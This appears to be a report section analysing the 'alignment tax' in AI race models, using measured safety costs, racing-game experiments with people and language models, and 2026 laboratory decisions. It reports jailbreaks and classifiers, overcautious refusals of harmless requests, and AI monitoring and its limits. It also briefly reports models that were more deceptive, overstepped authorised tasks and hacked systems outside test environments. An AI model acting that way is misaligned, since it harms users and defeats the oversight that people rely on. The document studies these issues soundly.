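The laboratories with the three-month testing programme would behave very differently across this range of κ. With the payoffs of the two-by-two race, the reckless equilibrium appears at a relative tax of 0.53 and the safe one disappears at 0.92. If κ is 0.08 or less, three months of delay amount to a relative tax of at most 0.24, so two self-interested laboratories would both run the tests without needing to trust each other. If κ is 0.28, the relative tax is 0.84, and whether both run the tests depends on trust. If κ is 0.49, the relative tax is 1.47, and both skip the tests.

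### Why a race to much stronger systems could differ

Market shares show what a lead is worth when customers can switch developers the next month. A developer that loses first place can win it back with its next model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly done. But if a system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume superintelligence would, rivals might not get another chance to take the lead. Sales figures can't show how much a one-month lead would be worth in that case.

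A one-month lead may also come to mean a much larger gap in capability. At today's average rate, a three-month lead amounts to three or four points on Epoch AI's index. In Gan's takeoff, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, and the second half of the capability gain takes only the last 3 of the 18 months. A laboratory three months behind would be only about halfway when the leader finished. Gan keeps κ constant, so a month's lead is worth the same whether the two systems are nearly equal or very different. Customers already prefer models near the frontier for programming, which is closely related to automated AI research.

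The published leads could also be misleading because they mostly compare released models. A laboratory using a much stronger system internally could be further ahead than public scores show, and that system could help its research before customers or rivals knew about it.

A lead could be worth less because followers learn from leaders, sometimes by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. In that case, an American laboratory that delayed its work by three months would lose less than three months of its lead over Chinese rivals. Its lead over other American laboratories would still shrink by the full three months unless they slowed down too or were also learning from its models.

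## How large the tax is in today's systems

The three-month testing programme in the two-by-two race is a made-up example, and most real safeguards with published measurements set developers back less. The alignment tax takes four forms: a model may perform worse after safety training, need extra computing power to monitor it, refuse harmless requests, or reach customers later because of testing. At the leading laboratories, the measured losses are equivalent to between a few days and about two months of progress. In several of the race models, a tax of that size is small enough to keep two rivals safe, but only if the safeguards prevent a substantial danger.

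### Performance lost in safety training

Researchers first studied this cost in chatbots. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* traces the work to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Lin and colleagues later found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Merging models recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

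More recent work looks at reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples to train an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful questions. They trained one version on short, fixed refusals and another on refusals that each followed a long chain of thought. The baseline was the same model without safety training. The table gives each model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions.

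| Version of the model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model without safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. The reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. For this model, the tax rose with the level of safety. But when Huang and colleagues gave the reasoned refusals to another model, LIMO32B, its score on hard science questions fell by 8 points and its answers did not become less harmful.

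These losses are probably larger than a leading laboratory would accept. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified because safety training comes last and includes no mathematics or science problems to maintain the model's reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate one adjustment that would make the model safer and another that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning. They report that this eliminates the tax on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

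However, their definition of the tax is generous. They compare the finished model with the model before safety training, and count the tax as zero if the score hasn't dropped. Since the safety training also includes new reasoning problems, a rival that used the same amount of training for reasoning alone might score higher than both models.

The tax is also small for other recent methods. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), the scores of four models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters changed only slightly on average across four general tests after safety training. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3 points, with an average loss of about 0.6. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data can improve its alignment with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes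 that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

The choice of baseline affects all these numbers. Few developers publish a version of their model without safety training, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses as its baseline copies of open models that have had their ability to refuse removed. This kind of comparison can measure the tax from refusals, but not what the developer might have built with the researchers and computing power that went into safety.

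### Computing power spent on watching the model

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, such as those about chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent compared with an unguarded model. The next version adds only about 1 percent.

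*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how classifiers came to need less computing power. The original classifiers checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could hide a dangerous request by using code words. A single classifier that read both together halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50 percent more computing power. To reduce this, the team added a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that needs almost no extra computing power. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to the single classifier.

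The finished system needs 3.5 percent as much computing power as the original, and testers found serious weaknesses in it about a quarter as often. Better engineering therefore cut the tax and improved safety at the same time. The 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the computing power needed to run a small one.

OpenAI reports a much higher overhead for monitoring its own models during research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to updating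 it), though the share varies a lot between tasks. Because the figure is relative only to monitored inference, the monitoring takes less than 20 percent of OpenAI's total computing power.

### Harmless requests refused

Anthropic's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, and the later version refuses 0.05 percent. Anthropic describes this as a drop of 87 percent. The drop was about a third when Cunningham and colleagues compared both systems in the same study, where the older one refused 0.073 percent of customers' requests.

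The tax also falls unevenly on users, which an average doesn't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first system wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can bear part of this tax as extra computing instead.

A more capable model may also be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. The more capable Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxins and 7 percent of the harmless sequences, so it was slightly less cautious but had a much lower tax. Haiku 4.5 never refused, which meant no tax but also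 no protection of this kind.

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved users, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, was for everyone else. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including those where the request was rightly diverted. Diversions are much more common in some professions than in others. Novelists lost almost none of the new model's benefit, but biologists lost much of it because Fable diverted most requests about biology and chemistry at launch.

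*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, uses a different baseline. Anthropic was not going to offer the public an unguarded Mythos, so the practical alternative for customers was to use Opus all the time. They lost nothing by that standard. A race model needs a comparison with an unguarded model of equal strength, because a rival might offer one.

### Time spent on testing

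Most published figures on testing time concern outside evaluators. miclchen collected them from developers' and evaluators' reports, with the help of an AI model, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. For GPT-5, in August 2025, METR got access four weeks before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had three working days. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of that model because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

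Some of this testing happens while the developer prepares the release, so three weeks of testing may delay a model by less than three weeks. The figures also leave out tests that developers run themselves. Even so, short testing periods don't necessarily mean that adequate testing is quick. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A developer that allows three days has a smaller tax because it does less testing, not because testing has become more efficient.

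Building safeguards can take longer than testing. Anthropic gave a limited group access to the first Mythos model in April 2026 and released Fable 5 about two months later, after improving its classifiers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. When it announced the pause in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

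### When safety costs nothing or pays for itself

Some safety work improves the product. In *Addition by Subtraction*, all four models gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Customers presumably value accurate answers as much as safety researchers do, so on this measure the tax was negative.

Capability and safety can also rise together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models, and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models. These models differ in many other ways, so the ranking cannot show how large an alignment tax their developers faced. Reasoning may improve safety only when developers also train for safety, since the model in Huang and colleagues' main experiment gave harmful answers more than three times as often after it learned to reason.

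Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason to add a safeguard in June 2026, when a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the American government to impose export controls and Anthropic suspended access to the model. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Any revenue lost to the classifier's mistakes was probably small compared with what Anthropic would have lost by keeping the model suspended. But the government, not customers, made the tax negative. Customers had complained about Anthropic's safeguards, as well as its prices and data retention, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Self-driving cars, whose buyers insist on safety, may therefore be a poor guide to chatbots whose failures mostly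 harm people other than the buyer.

### Whether the tax grows with capability

Engineers keep making each safeguard less burdensome, but stronger models need more safeguards. Anthropic's older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough for Fable 5, so it diverted most biology and chemistry questions. Fable 5.1, released in September, was better at hacking, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. Its classifiers still made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to intervene than those of the less capable Opus 5.

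OpenAI's rules tighten in a similar way. Once a model is as capable as its Sol models, the company requires monitoring for training and tests that involve tools. It extended this requirement to all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that it thought might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

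Requiring more safety from a model can also raise the tax, even when its capability changes little. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The overhead of the weapons classifiers fell more than twentyfold between versions, while the range of activity that developers watch or restrict grew within months, so neither trend clearly dominates so far.

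### From computing overhead to odds of winning

We have to convert a real overhead into a relative tax before we can compare it with the thresholds in the race models. OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring is a good candidate because it applies to research as well as to customers.

Suppose first that all of a laboratory's capability research is inference that needs monitoring, and that its computing budget is fixed. Each unit of research then takes 1.2 units of computing, so the laboratory does a sixth less research than a rival that has the same budget but doesn't monitor. This overstates the loss, because some of the computing goes to updating models and other work that needs no monitoring.

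Next, suppose that the computing power each laboratory has for research quadruples every year, and that progress depends on nothing else. Growth of 20 percent then takes

12 × ln(1.2)/ln(4) = 1.6 months,

so the laboratory that monitors stays 1.6 months behind its rival. If computing power only doubled each year, the delay would be 3.2 months, and if it grew tenfold, slightly under one month. Gan's calibration gives a similar answer by another route, since cutting a laboratory's research share by a sixth adds about one month to an 18-month race.

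A delay of 1.6 months is about as long as the median recent lead on Epoch AI's index. Multiplying the delay by Gan's contest sensitivity of 0.075 per month gives a relative tax of 0.12. The rival that skips monitoring then has odds of e^0.12, or 1.13 to 1, so it wins 53 percent of the time.

Whether a laboratory should accept that disadvantage depends on how much danger the monitoring removes. The next table uses the payoffs of the two-by-two race, and its last two columns give the chance of disaster that monitoring must eliminate to justify the disadvantage. The higher contest sensitivities come from the market-share comparisons in the previous section.

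| Contest sensitivity (per month) | Relative tax | Rival without monitoring wins | Danger needed for both to monitor if they trust each other | Danger needed without trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.12 | 53% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.44 | 61% | 9% | 12% |
| 0.49 | 0.77 | 68% | 13% | 23% |

At the 15 percent danger assumed in the two-by-two race, both laboratories would monitor in every row, although in the last row they would have to trust each other. If one laboratory also paused alone for two weeks, its delay would grow to two months. The relative tax in the last row would then be about 1.0, above the 0.92 at which the safe equilibrium disappears.

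The most uncertain number is how much monitoring lowers the chance of a disaster. OpenAI has published the tax its monitoring imposes, but not this reduction. If the reduction were 1 percent, self-interested laboratories would skip the monitoring in all three rows, even the one where skipping it raises the chance of winning by only 3 percentage points.

### Why a far more capable system could cost more

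Most of the alignment taxes above are for safeguards against misuse, which stop users from getting dangerous answers. In the race models, the disaster usually comes from the system itself, because its developer cannot control it. Training an AI model to refuse certain questions may carry a small tax because it changes so little. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a hypothesis that such training alters a model's refusals more readily than its broader knowledge and reasoning. The evidence covers only selected models, but if the hypothesis is right, changing what a highly capable system tries to achieve could take much more work than changing what it declines to discuss.

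Today's safeguards also rely on conditions that may not last. Fable 5 can pass a risky request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, because Anthropic considers it safe enough to answer. As the gap widens between the strongest model and the strongest one that is safe to use freely, customers lose more each time a request is passed down. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's reasoning and on staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false. Both would be less useful against a system that could hide its intentions or do serious damage in seconds.

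The published figures are also a biased sample, since they cover only safeguards that developers were willing to adopt. A method that doubled the cost of a model would probably never reach customers, so nobody would report its overhead. The adopted safeguards also don't provide the full safety assumed in the race models. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request), but a jailbreak led to export controls less than a month after the model's release.

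Where no adequate safety method exists, a careful developer has to wait until somebody finds one, and the tax is the length of the wait. OpenAI would like its safety documentation to become as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power stations, but acknowledges that this is hard because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. A developer that held itself to that standard could not predict whether the delay would be weeks or years.

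The tax on advanced systems could also turn out small. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and the probe in Anthropic's classifiers shows that one good idea can remove most of a safeguard's overhead. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, a problem that would take people years might delay a lab by only a few months. If solving it removed a 15 percent danger, then at a contest sensitivity of 0.075 two rivals could accept that delay even without trusting each other. At 0.49, they could accept only about five weeks.

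## Whether people, AI models and laboratories behave as the models assume

The race models assume that racers weigh the tax against the danger and choose whatever serves them best. If real racers don't do this, they may refuse the tax when accepting it would serve them better, or accept it when the models predict they would refuse. Two studies published in 2026 tested how people and language models behave in a simple AI race. AI companies also made several decisions that year about whether to slow down.

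### A race between human players

Domingos and Han ran the experiment with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a single race against one rival. In every round, each player chose either safe work, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

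Unsafe work also earned more points in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both worked safely and 2 points each if both worked unsafely. If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had worked unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

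If both players always work safely, each expects 59 points. If both always work unsafely, each expects 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Unsafe work is slightly better for the pair at the lowest risk and much worse at the other two.

To find the equilibria, Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. At 10 and 60 percent, both players work unsafely throughout in every equilibrium. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium has both players start safe and then copy each other, so neither ever works unsafely. Two always-safe players are never in equilibrium, because either could take one unsafe step at the start, work safely from then on, and win by half a step with little risk.

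The table compares these predictions with how often people chose safe work from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Best for the pair | Equilibrium | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% safe | 0% safe | 36% safe |
| 60% | 100% safe | 0% safe | 44% safe |
| 90% | 100% safe | 100% safe | 44% safe |

People were more careful than the equilibrium predicts at the two lower risks and far more reckless at the highest. The equilibrium predicts that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent would change everyone's behaviour, but it had no detectable effect. Domingos and Han planned that comparison in advance and added the 10 percent group later. Players in the 10 percent group chose safety about 8 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

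The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of working unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had worked unsafely in the previous round as if the rival had worked safely. This supports the view that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just worked safely, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of working unsafely by about a quarter. But this result is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for the player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that combines all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to work unsafely. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, and they warn that the patterns do not show cause and effect.

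A model in which players imitate successful strategies reportedly reproduces the main results. However, it fits best when payoffs have 200 times less influence on which strategies spread than in the model's reference version. At that setting, players choose almost at random, so the good fit is poor evidence that people were responding to their incentives.

Inexperience may explain some of this. The participants raced only once, so they could not learn from earlier races, and their bonus was only a few pounds. AI companies have far more at stake and can pay people to think about strategy, but they may also get only one decisive race.

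### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) repeats the game with language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The next table shows how often five of them chose safe work, based on ten races per model at each level of risk.

| Model | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 42% | 50% | 43% |
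| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 37% |

None of these models made the sudden switch between 60 and 90 percent that the equilibrium requires. The two OpenAI models barely responded to the risk, while the three Gemini models gradually became more careful as it rose.

Claude Opus 5, which the researchers also tested, did switch sharply, but at a lower risk. It nearly always worked unsafely at 10 percent risk and safely at 90 percent. Its overall rate of unsafe work in the first five rounds was 33 percent, which implies that it was also nearly always safe at 60 percent. These choices are the best for the pair at each risk level, possibly because two copies of a model tend to choose the same way and so can cooperate without a promise. Models from rival companies might not cooperate this way.

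An AI model can match the human average without behaving like a person. In the first five rounds, people worked unsafely 56 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 nano did so 54 percent of the time. But the rival's previous choice accounted for 48 percent of the information a statistical model used to predict people's decisions, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano's.

The models may also have misunderstood the game. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its rate of unsafe work rose from 52 to 61 percent when they told it the immediate consequences of each choice. If a model cannot work out its payoffs, its choices are weak evidence of whether racers follow their incentives. The test did not cover the five models in the table, so it is unclear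 which of them understood the race.

Instructions had a larger effect than danger did on any model in the table. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive was very willing to take risks. Across the seven models that received these instructions, describing the executive as willing to take risks raised the rate of unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points. Domingos and Han measured people's own attitudes to risk with a choice of gambles, and these attitudes did not predict how people raced.

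### What the games can show about the tax

Both studies varied the danger but kept unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work, so the alignment tax was always a third of a player's speed. They can therefore test whether players switch between safe and unsafe work when the danger crosses a threshold, but not how large a tax people or models would accept. In most race models, the outcome depends on how the tax compares with the danger it removes, so people who ignore a large change in danger might also ignore a large change in the tax. This inference is indirect, and nobody has tested it.

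Changing the speed advantage in this game would probably not have revealed a threshold either. For two players who each stick to one choice throughout, mutual safety is an equilibrium if the maximum risk is above 51.5 percent. If unsafe work were 5 percent faster instead of 50, that figure would fall only to 50.2 percent under Domingos and Han's payoff formulas. The size of the speed advantage hardly matters because the player in front wins the whole prize, however small the lead, as in Han and colleagues' original model.

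A better test would include luck or differences in skill, so that a small lead improved a player's odds without guaranteeing victory. Researchers could then vary the speed advantage and see when players stopped choosing safety. They could also make a disaster hurt both players. In the existing game, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and a player can avoid all danger by staying slightly behind.

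### OpenAI's delayed model

Laboratories have much more at stake than the players in these experiments, but their decisions are harder to interpret. A laboratory that accepts a delay may be choosing to bear an alignment tax, or it may be protecting its reputation, avoiding lawsuits or satisfying a government.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the closest example of a developer bearing the alignment tax alone. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and no agreement required its rivals to wait until then.

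The tax was probably small. Customers waited at most two months longer for a new model, and perhaps less if OpenAI had already planned the successor. At Gan's contest sensitivity of 0.075 per month, a two-month delay is a relative tax of 0.15, which would give an equal rival a 54 percent chance of winning. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in September. A company in that position can tolerate a short delay more easily than one that is behind.

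The delay may not have been an alignment tax, because releasing the model could have cost OpenAI more. According to the Reuters report, *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the shelved model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Many customers would not want such a model, especially if they planned to let it work unsupervised.

The company also had to consider its reputation and possible legal claims. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. A model that exceeds its authority could cause more such incidents, and the victims might sue. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking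 outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Government pressure is another possible explanation. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. A company that expects officials to examine a model has less reason to press ahead with it after it fails the company's own tests.

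So the episode is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes delay a product for a month or two without waiting for rivals to do the same. It is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if safety required a year's delay and customers wanted the unsafe model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so it no longer promised to bear a potentially large alignment tax alone. It was still willing to bear some tax, since it later spent about two months improving its classifiers before releasing a version of Mythos to the public.

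In January, a month before the decision, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said that their company would stop if the other did. Together, these statements and the decision fit the view that restraint depends on trust. A company facing a trust dilemma could honestly say this and still refuse to stop first, because it would lose ground if its rival carried on.

But the same two actions would also suit a company that never intended to stop. A company gives up nothing by making a conditional promise if the condition is unlikely to be met, whereas an unconditional promise might force it to halt its most profitable work. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision.

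Legal and financial concerns might also have contributed to the decision. A company that breaks a public commitment risks accusations that it misled customers or investors, which would matter more if it hoped to sell shares to the public. By September, according to Basu, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus appeared seven months after the decision, so it is not evidence of what motivated the decision.

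The decision does make one of the race models' predictions easier to test. While the commitments stood, Anthropic might have paused to keep its word. If it pauses now, that explanation is less likely, and its rivals' behaviour at the time will be more informative.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is the closest companies have come to jointly accepting the alignment tax. Its first requirement is that companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This monitoring should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

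Companies were already taking some of the safety measures that the accord calls for. OpenAI, for example, had announced in August that it was expanding its monitoring. We therefore cannot tell from a company's signature whether it would accept a new alignment tax only if its rivals did. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

If the companies face a trust dilemma, the accord gives them little reason to trust each other. It calls for an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A rival would still have to take the company's word that it had carried out the checks and fixed any problems. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino.

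Companies had reasons to sign the accord even if they expected their rivals to ignore it. It followed a series of embarrassing security incidents, and publicly promising better controls could reassure customers. Signing might also delay stricter regulation, since Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, so signing could give a company more influence over what any such law required. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

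### The case for waiting together

Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month. Fudenberg and Koh write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon said they supported it. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. All four leaders had endorsed slower development in principle, but their companies continued to compete. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

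In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Every leading laboratory would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he is clearly offering to accept the alignment tax if rivals have to accept it too.

Laboratories may need a law to make them wait that long, depending on how much a small lead is worth. The next table uses the payoffs from the two-by-two race and assumes that waiting would remove a 15 percent chance of disaster.

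| Contest sensitivity (per month) | Relative tax of a 60-day wait | Relative tax of a 90-day wait | What two equal laboratories would do without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.23 | Both wait, even without trust |
| 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.84 | Both wait if they trust each other |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 | Neither waits |

At the lowest sensitivity, which best fits recent competition between leading laboratories, Anthropic would lose little by waiting alone. Amodei might still want a law for several reasons. Anthropic may expect a lead to matter much more once AI does most AI research. The waits would also add up, since the rule would apply each time a much stronger model was ready to help build its successor. Three waits would take six to nine months, a relative tax of 0.45 to 0.68 even at the lowest sensitivity. Two laboratories need to trust each other once the tax exceeds 0.53. Or Anthropic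 may believe that a single wait removes much less than a 15 percent danger, which would give it little reason to wait alone at any of these sensitivities.

Laboratories might also support a common delay out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A leading laboratory would keep its lead during a delay and still have its existing products to sell. Proposing a law would also make it look responsible, even if the law never passed. A laboratory could have these motives and also sincerely fear disaster, so evidence of one would not rule out the other.

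Support for a common rule does not show which kind of race the companies think they are in, because they would have reason to want such a rule in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a trust dilemma if they doubted that their rivals would wait. The most informative test would be for one company to stop first and let outsiders verify that it had. If its rivals then stopped without a law, they would be behaving as expected in a trust dilemma. If they sped up, better inspections alone would be unlikely to restrain them.
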